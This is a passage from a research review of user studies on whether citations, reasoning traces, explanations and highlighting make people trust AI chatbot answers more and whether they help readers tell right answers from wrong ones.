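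Political answers are a harder test because readers often already have a view. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) showed people screenshots of six chatbot answers on subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The answers took a liberal, moderate or conservative position, and half of them had three citations. Among the 66 participants who described themselves as liberal or conservative, citations made no significant difference to trust, but agreement with the answer did. On seven-point scales, people rated answers that matched their politics about half a point higher for competence, and almost a full point higher for morality, than answers that challenged their politics. The sample is too small to rule out an effect the size of Li and Aral's, but the results suggest that citations affect trust much less than agreement does on these subjects.

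### Endorsement, the chance to check, or evidence

Ding and colleagues offer two theories of why citations raise trust. The first is social proof, the tendency to accept something because other people appear to accept it. A citation looks like an endorsement by whoever published the source. The second comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trusting someone as not monitoring them. A citation gives readers a way to monitor the chatbot, which may reassure them even if they never use it. People may also simply read the source and find that it supports the answer.

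If citations work as social proof, five should raise trust more than one, and it should matter who is cited. Neither prediction fits the experiment by Ding and colleagues well, since the number of citations made no difference and participants rarely saw whose pages were cited. The preference for more citations in *Search Arena* fits better. So does a study summarised in Technion's *Who says that's true?*, in which people using a chatbot often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information. Social proof could also explain why citations did not help with political answers, because a source does not work as an endorsement if the reader distrusts it.

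The chance to check explains more of the results. One link is enough to make an answer look checkable, and an irrelevant link does this as well as a relevant one until somebody opens it. Baier's account also predicts that people will check the answers they doubt, and Ding and colleagues found lower trust ratings where participants had checked. Their abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", but this is a correlation, and doubt could have led to the checking. Their measure of checking is also rough. With five citations, 59 of 101 participants checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 who saw a single citation, but some of the extra checks may have been only the mouse passing over a longer row of citation numbers.

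The study of the Beyoncé answer complicates this explanation, because people trusted the system more with citations but found its answer harder to check. Do and colleagues asked how easy it was to determine whether the answer was accurate, with higher ratings meaning easier. The average fell from 4.29 without citations to 3.81 with either reference numbers or highlights. Some participants commented that the markings were overwhelming or distracting. The researchers recommend letting users turn the markings off, or even removing them where easy checking matters more than high trust.

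If citations reassure people by making an answer checkable, it seems the answer only has to look checkable. How easy checking feels may also be a poor guide to how well people do it. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, highlighting made people faster and slightly more accurate, and Do and colleagues didn't measure accuracy.

The evidence that people respond to what a source contains comes mainly from cases where they looked at it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, when participants checked random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, as one would expect if they noticed that the links were useless. But most participants rated most answers without checking the links, so what the sources contained can explain only a small part of the average increase in trust.

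One reader can have several of these reasons at once. A participant in the study by Łajewska and Balog complained that one answer's numbers "can't be verified" and added that the other's sources "look authoritative". An experiment could separate the effect of being able to check a source from the effect of its endorsement by naming the same publisher in two versions of an answer and letting readers open the source in only one. The study of political answers came close to this by accident, because it showed readers screenshots, in which they couldn't open the links. It found no effect of citations, but its small sample and divisive topics could explain that as well as the missing links could.

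## Does seeing the model's reasoning make people trust it more?

In experiments, people usually accepted more of a model's answers when they saw its rationale. The increase was one to four percentage points in the largest experiment and up to nine in a smaller one with harder questions. A rationale gives readers an argument, which may persuade them whether or not they examine it closely, whereas a citation gives them a way to check the answer. Whether people also accepted more wrong answers seems to depend on the kind of rationale.

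### A hiring task with private information

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could study ten past hiring decisions to work out whom the employer tended to hire. They first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. A third saw no reasoning, a third saw one paragraph of it, and a third saw three paragraphs.

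After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third rating, for personality fit, and used all three ratings for another 20. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this third rating. They had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who saw two ratings and less accurate than people who saw all three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
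|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the third rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Both brief and extensive reasoning significantly raised agreement in the second phase. In the first phase, only extensive reasoning did, though the increase for brief reasoning was close to significant (p = 0.053). The accuracy gains were significantly smaller in both groups that saw reasoning.

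All decisions were yes or no, so whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The extra agreement helped in the first phase because the AI was right more often in these cases, so people who switched to its recommendation tended to become more accurate. It hurt in the second phase because the participant was now right more often, since they could see, for example, that a candidate with modest qualifications had an excellent rating for personality fit. Participants in every group followed the AI less once they had this third rating, but agreement fell by 11.5 points among those who saw no reasoning and by only about 9 among those who did.

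People who saw reasoning probably started from a higher accuracy in the first phase, so their smaller gains make the harm in the second phase look larger than it was. If reasoning only moved people towards the AI's recommendation, accuracy in the first phase could not have risen by more than agreement did, which was 2.0 points for extensive reasoning. The gain from the third rating was 3.2 points smaller than without reasoning, so at least 1.2 of those points must be accuracy lost in the second phase. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 0.7 points for brief reasoning.

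Chen, Gao and Liang describe higher agreement as higher trust, but agreement measures reliance. They asked about trust in AI only before the task. The agreement rates also include decisions where participants had already reached the AI's conclusion on their own, so the effect when they disagreed with the AI was probably larger than the table suggests.

The participants did not see Gemini's raw reasoning trace. For the extensive version, the researchers prompted the model for three reasons "that support the final decision", written in the first person as if it were still working out the answer. For the brief version, they told it not to give conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Chen, Gao and Liang suggest in their introduction that model reasoning naturally contains signs of inconsistency and uncertainty, which might help people judge it, but their prompts probably removed most of these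 signs.

In one example from the paper, the brief rationale for rejecting a candidate cites a "clear case" in which the employer had turned down someone with better education and the same experience. It omits two past candidates who had identical ratings but opposite outcomes, so participants could have missed that education and experience could not settle every case. The experiment therefore tested a one-sided argument presented as thinking, and a trace that included the model's doubts might have had a different effect.

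### Does a longer rationale persuade more?

In the paper's example, the extensive rationale has about 180 words and the brief one about 60. Yet agreement in the two groups differed by less than one point in each phase. Chen, Gao and Liang note that this contradicts earlier research on persuasion, which generally found that more elaborate arguments were more persuasive.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did find that the length of an explanation affected people's trust in the answer. In their main experiment on length, 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answers to exam or trivia questions were right. The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence, in a median of nine words. Depending on the model, the median was 24 to 34 words for the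 middle length and 64 to 115 for the longest.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident when the explanations were long. The longer explanations induced trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person would rate a random right answer above a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two. The researchers suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

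The two experiments agree that some explanation is more convincing than none. They disagree about whether more explanation adds to the effect, and there are several plausible reasons for this:

- **Comparison:** Each person in the hiring task saw only one length, while those in the other experiment saw all three mixed together over 40 questions. A long explanation may stand out only beside shorter ones.
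- **Knowledge:** Hiring participants had the past cases in front of them and had already made a decision. Most participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues knew little about the exam subjects, so they had less to go on apart from the text.
- **Measurement:** A probability estimate can register a slight rise in confidence that would not change a yes-or-no decision.
- **Content:** The extensive hiring rationale added two more arguments for a decision that the first paragraph had already justified from the same ten cases. In the other experiment, a long explanation could contain facts or steps that the short one left out.

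The longer explanations may also have weakened the model's expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the model's wording was, which strongly affected people's confidence. One long explanation in the paper starts with the model "not completely sure" of an answer about two colliding carts, but ends with a statement that the answer is right. A reader could reasonably be more confident after reading this than after reading only "I am not sure". In such cases, the effect of length would come partly from the content of the added text.

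Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that a medium length is best. They asked 24 professionals to judge a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the wrong answers when the text was of medium length, compared with 25% when it was short and 31% when long. However, the researchers sorted existing answers by word count instead of writing each answer at three lengths. Only seven answers were wrong, so each length group contained just a few wrong answers, and the medium-length ones may simply have had more obvious mistakes.

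### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared a real reasoning trace with other rationales and with no rationale. They chose maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who would understand some of the reasoning but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment.

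The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are public. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by a second model
- the answer with a post-hoc explanation of why it was correct, written by a third model
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which the third model argued both for and against it

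The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, along with d′, the measure of sensitivity, calculated here from those two rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
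| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and even slightly better than people who saw two-sided explanations. The researchers conclude that both traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but these figures do not support that conclusion for traces.

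The conclusion fits post-hoc explanations better, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that explanations increased reliance on both. Even so, acceptance rose by 13.6 points for right answers and only 3.8 points for wrong ones, so the explanations may have contained some useful information.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone. Summaries also improved both, though by less, even though Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation did so. People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation, which matters most where a mistake has serious consequences.

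The researchers' third claim is that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with the answer alone. But in their table, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% with two-sided explanations to 43.9% with post-hoc ones in the other four conditions. They acknowledge the high baseline in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge.

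All these differences are uncertain because each group had so few people. The appendix reports significance tests, but they compare each condition only with two-sided explanations, so Palod and colleagues did not test whether traces, summaries or post-hoc explanations differed from the answer alone. The tests found two significant differences in people's judgments. People judged more answers correctly with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with post-hoc ones (p = 0.017). Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy or in acceptance of correct or wrong answers.

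Even the two significant results depend on adjusting for differences between people and questions. In the appendix's unadjusted comparison of the percentages, both differences are compatible with no effect. For accuracy, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 points lower with two-sided explanations to 17.0 points higher.

A rough calculation for traces gives similar results. If every judgment were independent, the 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Traces widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by 14.8 points, with a margin of about 19. The real margins are probably wider because each person judged several answers. It is plausible but not established that traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

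### Why might arguments against an answer help?

A two-sided explanation reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. Compared with a post-hoc explanation, it lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points and of wrong answers by 11.1 points. Some of this effect may therefore come from readers being more cautious about all answers. The rest would have to come from objections that were more convincing when the answer was wrong.

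The paper's example shows how this could work. The answer to a calculus problem is right, and the argument against it is mostly a list of mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. An attentive reader could notice that it gives no evidence that the model made any of them. For a wrong answer, the model might be able to point to an actual error. Palod and colleagues did not analyse whether its objections were better for wrong answers, so this explanation is untested.

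An earlier fact-checking experiment, which inspired the two-sided condition, also suggests that caution plays a part. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that people given explanations, whether one-sided or contrastive, were less confident in both their right and wrong judgments than people given retrieved passages. But people were still overconfident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

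Familiarity with the problem may also matter. Before each answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Among those who might find it, accuracy was highest with two-sided explanations, at 64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the solution, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided explanations. Arguments against an answer may make knowledgeable readers doubt what they know, although these subgroups are small. Among those who could not solve the problem, accuracy was highest with traces, at 58.9%, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest.

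### The explanation people found most helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The post-hoc explanations, which people most often found helpful, were written by a different model and played no part in producing the answers. The traces came from the model that produced the answers, though they may not accurately show how it reached them.

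The low rating is understandable given what a trace contains. R1's trace for the calculus problem includes a doubt about a rule it has just used ("But wait: Is that property always valid?") and ends with lines about how to format the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants similarly rated R1's raw traces as less interpretable than summaries, post-hoc explanations or verified correct traces, and as more demanding and frustrating to read.

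Traces that people disliked may still have been useful. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. They were right more often in the second case, with 66.7% of judgments correct compared with 55.8%. The paper's percentages can be turned back into counts, which show where people distinguished right from wrong:

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
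|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Participants who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Those who did not were much more selective, accepting about half of the right answers and fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. This may be because traces leading to wrong answers sometimes showed signs that something was wrong, which a polished explanation would have hidden. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

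Companies that choose formats by asking users what they like would have favoured the post-hoc explanation in this study, but users accepted wrong answers most often with that format.

### Effort, fluency or the argument itself

Chen, Gao and Liang call displayed reasoning a "powerful persuasive heuristic", meaning that people treat it as a sign of a good answer instead of weighing the argument. There are two common versions of this idea. In one, people see visible reasoning as a sign of effort and expect more careful work to give better results. In the other, people find a fluent text easy to read and mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. The hiring experiment did not test either version against the simpler possibility that people found the arguments convincing. The rationales cited real past cases, and participants could learn from them how to use the record.

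People can judge the same text differently depending on how it appears on screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one almost at once. Texts that were shown both ways won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial and incorrect more often.

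In the hiring experiment, watching the reasoning appear word by word might have raised agreement regardless of its content. Participants who were not shown reasoning instead watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking". The researchers matched the waiting time for the spinner and the brief reasoning, so a longer wait cannot explain the effect of the brief version.

Statements that contain no reasoning can also make a chatbot seem more capable. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that gave advice on habits and difficult feelings. Some participants first saw a "thinking" message that promised expert guidance based on evidence but gave no argument for the advice that followed. People saw this version as competent and trustworthy, whereas a version with no visible thinking seemed to make minimal effort. However, the message claimed expertise, so people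 may have believed that claim rather than responded to signs of effort.

Other results don't fit the effort explanation well. Three paragraphs of reasoning should look like more work than one, but they did not increase agreement in the hiring task. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found no detectable benefit when an answer that had already started to appear took longer to finish. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated answers as more thoughtful after waiting 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, but their trust varied little. Appearing to take effort may therefore not be enough to raise trust.

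Fluency has similar problems as an explanation. R1's traces were hard to read, yet people who saw them accepted as many right answers as people who saw polished post-hoc explanations. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how much people's confidence changed. Style may affect how closely people read more than how much they trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues found that a confident tone made people less likely to notice flawed reasoning but did not change their reported trust.

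Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose telling people that software sets the pace at which text appears. This should weaken the effect if people infer effort from the pace, but not if unfolding text is easier to read. To test fluency, researchers could rewrite the argument in clumsy language. They could also replace it with equally long and polished text that gives no reason for the answer. If acceptance rose as much as it does with the real argument, the argument would not be what persuaded people.

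Another test is to compare right and wrong answers, since effort and fluency alone should raise acceptance of both by similar amounts. The closest available comparison uses the post-hoc explanations in the study by Palod and colleagues, because the same model wrote all of them under the same word limit. Acceptance rose by about ten points more for right answers than for wrong ones, but with 25 people in each group, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

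## Do sources and reasoning help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, sources helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, while written explanations made them more likely to agree with both. In a smaller experiment, coloured highlights that linked a model's reasoning to the question made readers faster but worse at catching mistakes. Whether such a cue improves decisions overall depends on how often the model is right and how serious a missed error is.

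### Watching people use ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) began by asking 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with 33 of these. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with 9. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (an average of 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

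Participants then retried the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of these cases they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking the sources. Participants still agreed with a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they had looked at sources.

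### Explanations and sources had different effects on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then ran the experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions that had two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web, and nobody learned during the task which answers were right.

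| Theta's answer | Shown with it | Agreed with Theta | Answered correctly | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing | 67.2% | 67.2% | 4.55 |
| Right | Explanation | 78.2% | 78.2% | 5.26 |
| Right | Sources | 73.4% | 73.4% | 5.50 |
| Right | Both | 79.9% | 79.9% | 5.83 |
| Wrong | Nothing | 78.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Wrong | Explanation | 82.8% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Wrong | Sources | 68.2% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
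| Wrong | Both | 76.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

When answers had no sources, adding explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. When answers had no explanations, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0. The difference between these two effects of sources was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The researchers do not list the 6.2-point rise among their significant results, so the evidence that sources make people accept more right answers is weaker than the evidence that sources affect right and wrong answers differently.

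Unusually, the participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones, because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions based on two books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. One asks whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. The answer is the trench, but many people would guess the moon, and would then agree with a wrong answer from Theta without relying on it.

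Sensitivity (d′), calculated here from the agreement rates, was therefore below zero for bare answers (−0.33) and answers with explanations (−0.17), but slightly above zero for answers with sources (0.15) and answers with both (0.10). Sources thus took people from worse than guessing to a little better. They might help less on easier questions, where readers can already spot many errors themselves.

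Explanations raised agreement more for right answers than for wrong ones. Because half of the answers were right, participants answered 47.7% of questions correctly with explanations and 44.5% with bare answers. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with post-hoc explanations of science problems.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here too. When Theta was wrong, participants who saw sources answered less than a third of the questions correctly, but they were almost as confident (5.43) as when it was right (5.50).

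Explanations and sources together raised people's ratings by less than the sum of their separate effects. For right answers, explanations alone raised confidence by 0.71 points and sources alone by 0.95, but both together raised it by 1.28 rather than the 1.66 they add up to. The shortfall was larger for participants' ratings of how well each response justified its answer. Part of that larger shortfall is due to the 7-point scale, since adding the separate effects would have given a rating of 7.39. The scale's limit does not explain the shortfall in confidence, where the rating would have been 6.21. One plausible reason is that an explanation and a list of links reassure people in partly the same way, so each adds less when the other is present.

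### Why did sources help here when random links raised trust elsewhere?

Kim and colleagues took the sources in this experiment from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that all of them were real, relevant to the question and mostly accurate. A wrong answer therefore often appeared above a link to a page that contradicted it. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with its sources. Consistent with this, when answers came without explanations, sources added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on a right answer and 30 seconds to the time they spent on a wrong one.

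Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a link and 24.2% of those where they did not, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. Weighted by how often people clicked, cases with an opened link accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. The rest is harder to explain. Seeing the web addresses may have made some people reconsider, but people who click may also differ from people who don't.

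Even random links seemed to raise trust in the study by Ding and colleagues, but that study differed from the experiment with Theta. Ding and colleagues changed only the links, not the answers, so a bad link was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Their participants also rarely checked the links and never had to decide whether an answer was right. In the Theta experiment, participants had to find the right answer, and the full addresses of the sources appeared below each response.

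The two sets of results are compatible because a link can make an answer look better supported to readers who don't open it and expose a mistake to those who do. Both seem to have happened with Theta, because 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers without sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". These participants were judging answers by the presence of links, the kind of cue that produces induced trust. They may have noticed the cue only because they saw answers with and without links in turn.

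Neither experiment deliberately paired wrong answers with bad sources. Kim and colleagues warn that useless or broken links might make a response look more trustworthy and so increase reliance on it. A relevant source can also repeat the AI's mistake, and a careful reader who checks it will then become more confident in the wrong answer.

Two newer studies also asked people to judge answers, and both suggest that source text helps. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers that contained known errors. They judged the answers about as well with passages retrieved from the source document as with the whole document, and they were faster with the passages. An AI explanation of whether the source supported the answer also made them fast, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse. In a fact-checking study in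 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could click to reveal two evidence passages, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. People may therefore look at evidence much more often when it is one click away and they have to accept or reject a verdict.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

Readers can also spot an error when an explanation contradicts itself. In the think-aloud study, one ChatGPT response named Paris as the more frequent host of the Summer Olympics but listed two Games each for Paris and Tokyo. Participants who noticed such contradictions often asked follow-up questions and sometimes found the right answer.

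Theta's responses contained similar contradictions by chance. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers included statements that could not all be true, while none of the explanations for right answers did. In one response, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half in Brazil.

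Participants agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Contradictions therefore helped, but participants still usually agreed with the wrong answer. Without an explanation, they agreed in 73.2% of cases, so a self-contradictory explanation protected them only slightly better than none.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than the main results, because Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions at random. Only three questions had them, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Anyone can see that 213 is not two-thirds of 430, but perhaps only a doctor would notice a contradiction in a long medical answer.

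Wrong answers in ordinary use may contain fewer contradictions than those in the study. The researchers got wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong option was correct. This may have produced false conclusions supported by partly accurate facts, which is how the Brazil response contradicted itself. If a model starts with the wrong facts, its explanation can be consistent. However, the researchers found that the responses resembled those they got by simply asking the question.

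Software can look for contradictions between several answers as well as within one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested a method for maths problems that compares a solution with others from the same model and rewrites the explanation to show where they disagree. The method helped other language models, acting as readers, judge whether answers were right. Changing the explanation's style without adding information about disagreements did not help them.

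### Highlighted reasoning was faster to check but hid more errors

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied Highlighted Chain of Thought, a format that combines reasoning with attribution. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning step by step, with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colours so a reader can trace a number in the reasoning back to the question.

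The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with two minutes per answer. The answers were to arithmetic problems or questions about a passage, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One randomly chosen group saw the highlights, while the other saw the same text without them. The last two rows of the table are approximate values calculated for this report from the group averages.

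| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Readiness to accept (c, lower means readier) | −0.45 | −0.11 |

Students with highlights accepted right answers 5.7 percentage points more often and wrong answers 17.4 percentage points more often. They were also quicker, but slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

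The harm is better established than the benefit. The students varied widely, and a rough calculation that assumes equal groups gives a margin of error of about 13 points for the 17-point loss on wrong answers and about 12 points for the 6-point gain on right ones. Only the loss is larger than its margin of error.

The time limit makes the gain even less certain. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect". This rule would mostly have affected students without highlights, who were slower, making them look worse on right answers and better on wrong ones. Suppose that 7% of their answers timed out and none did in the group with highlights. Without the timed-out answers, students without highlights would have accepted about 85% of the right answers, the same as students with highlights, and would still have caught about 70% of the wrong ones. Highlights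 would then have saved time but not improved accuracy.

The errors that students missed suggest why highlights can mislead. In one problem, a fog bank takes 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city that is 85 miles wide. The model divided 85 by 5 to get 17, then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show that a number came from the question, but not that the multiplication is right. Another problem was to count the field goals a kicker had scored in the last quarter of a match. The model counted two and missed a third, which it had not highlighted. A reader who looked only at the coloured text would have found two field goals and agreed with the model.

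Eisenstein and colleagues found that highlighting the key text in a passage made people slightly better at judging answers. Those highlights pointed readers to evidence they could compare with a short answer. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, the highlights also mark parts of the model's own argument, which may make the argument look verified. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains their different results.

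### How accurate must a model be for a cue to help?

A cue that makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones can still improve decisions if the model is usually right. Let p be the share of answers that are right. Let G be the gain in correct verdicts on right answers, and L the loss in correct verdicts on wrong ones. The change in the share of all answers that people judge correctly is then

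pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is above a break-even accuracy of

p* = L / (G + L)

For highlights, G is 5.66 points and L is 17.38, so p* is 17.38 / 23.04, or about 75%. If the model is right less often than that, readers judge more answers correctly without the highlights.

The formula treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, but often they are not. Accepting a wrong answer about a drug dose may harm a patient, which is worse than the few minutes someone may lose looking up a correct answer they rejected. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy becomes kL / (G + kL). With k = 3, it rises to about 90% for highlights.

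| What the designer adds | Gain on right answers (G) | Loss on wrong answers (L) | Break-even accuracy | If errors cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights, to reasoning | 5.7 | 17.4 | 75% | 90% |
| Explanation, to a bare answer | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% | 56% |
| Explanation, to an answer with sources | 6.5 | 8.7 | 57% | 80% |
| Sources, to a bare answer | 6.2 | −10.0 | None | None |
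| Sources, to an answer with an explanation | 1.7 | −5.9 | None | None |

The last four rows use the results for Theta. Sources have no break-even accuracy because they improved verdicts on both right and wrong answers. Without sources, explanations helped overall even when the model's accuracy was low, but when readers already had sources, explanations helped overall only if the model was right more than 57% of the time. These figures are based on unusually hard questions and uncertain averages, so they are more useful as illustrations of the trade-off than as targets for designers.

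Nguyen and colleagues made a similar estimate for 17 sets of questions by multiplying the students' rates by the accuracy of five models. They concluded that highlights would raise the share of correct verdicts by 3.3 points on average, since the models were usually right. They estimated that plain text would do better on a set of spatial puzzles, because every model was right less than 75% of the time on those.

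Highlights beat plain text, but when a model is accurate enough, readers would do better still by accepting every answer without reading it. If a share p of the model's answers is right, a reader who accepts them all judges a share p correctly, while readers with highlights judge 0.8448p + 0.5483(1 − p) correctly. Accepting everything does better once p exceeds 0.5483 / 0.7035, or about 78%. On one set of arithmetic problems, a model was right 83.7% of the time with highlights, and the researchers estimate that readers would judge 79.7% of its answers correctly, four points less than if they had accepted them all.

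Highlights therefore gave the best results only for models that are right between about 75% and 78% of the time. For less accurate models, plain text worked better, and for more accurate ones, it was better to accept every answer without judging it. If errors count three times as much, highlights are best between about 90% and 91%, which is still a narrow range. The reliable benefit of highlights was that people judged answers faster.

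This does not mean that people should stop checking accurate models. When most answers are right, a cue can raise the share of correct verdicts merely by making people accept more answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to answers that readers would have judged correctly without the explanation and those they would have misjudged.

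By this measure, more accurate models did not give better explanations. Language models acting as readers tended to be worst at judging answers from the most accurate of seven models, mainly because they missed more of its wrong answers. Training a model on people's preferences had a similar effect in one case. The AI readers used explanations to catch 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers that had seemed right without one before this training, but only 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all explanations more fluent and so removes signs of error. They also tested 19 students on maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with an explanation, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. If human readers respond like the AI ones, they would catch fewer errors in current models' answers than these experiments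 suggest.

### Does trust follow accuracy when people use the same assistant again?

The break-even calculation assumes that people accept answers at the same rates however accurate the model is. But users might learn to rely more on a good assistant and less on a bad one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments and found that people learned to do this only when someone told them the right answers.

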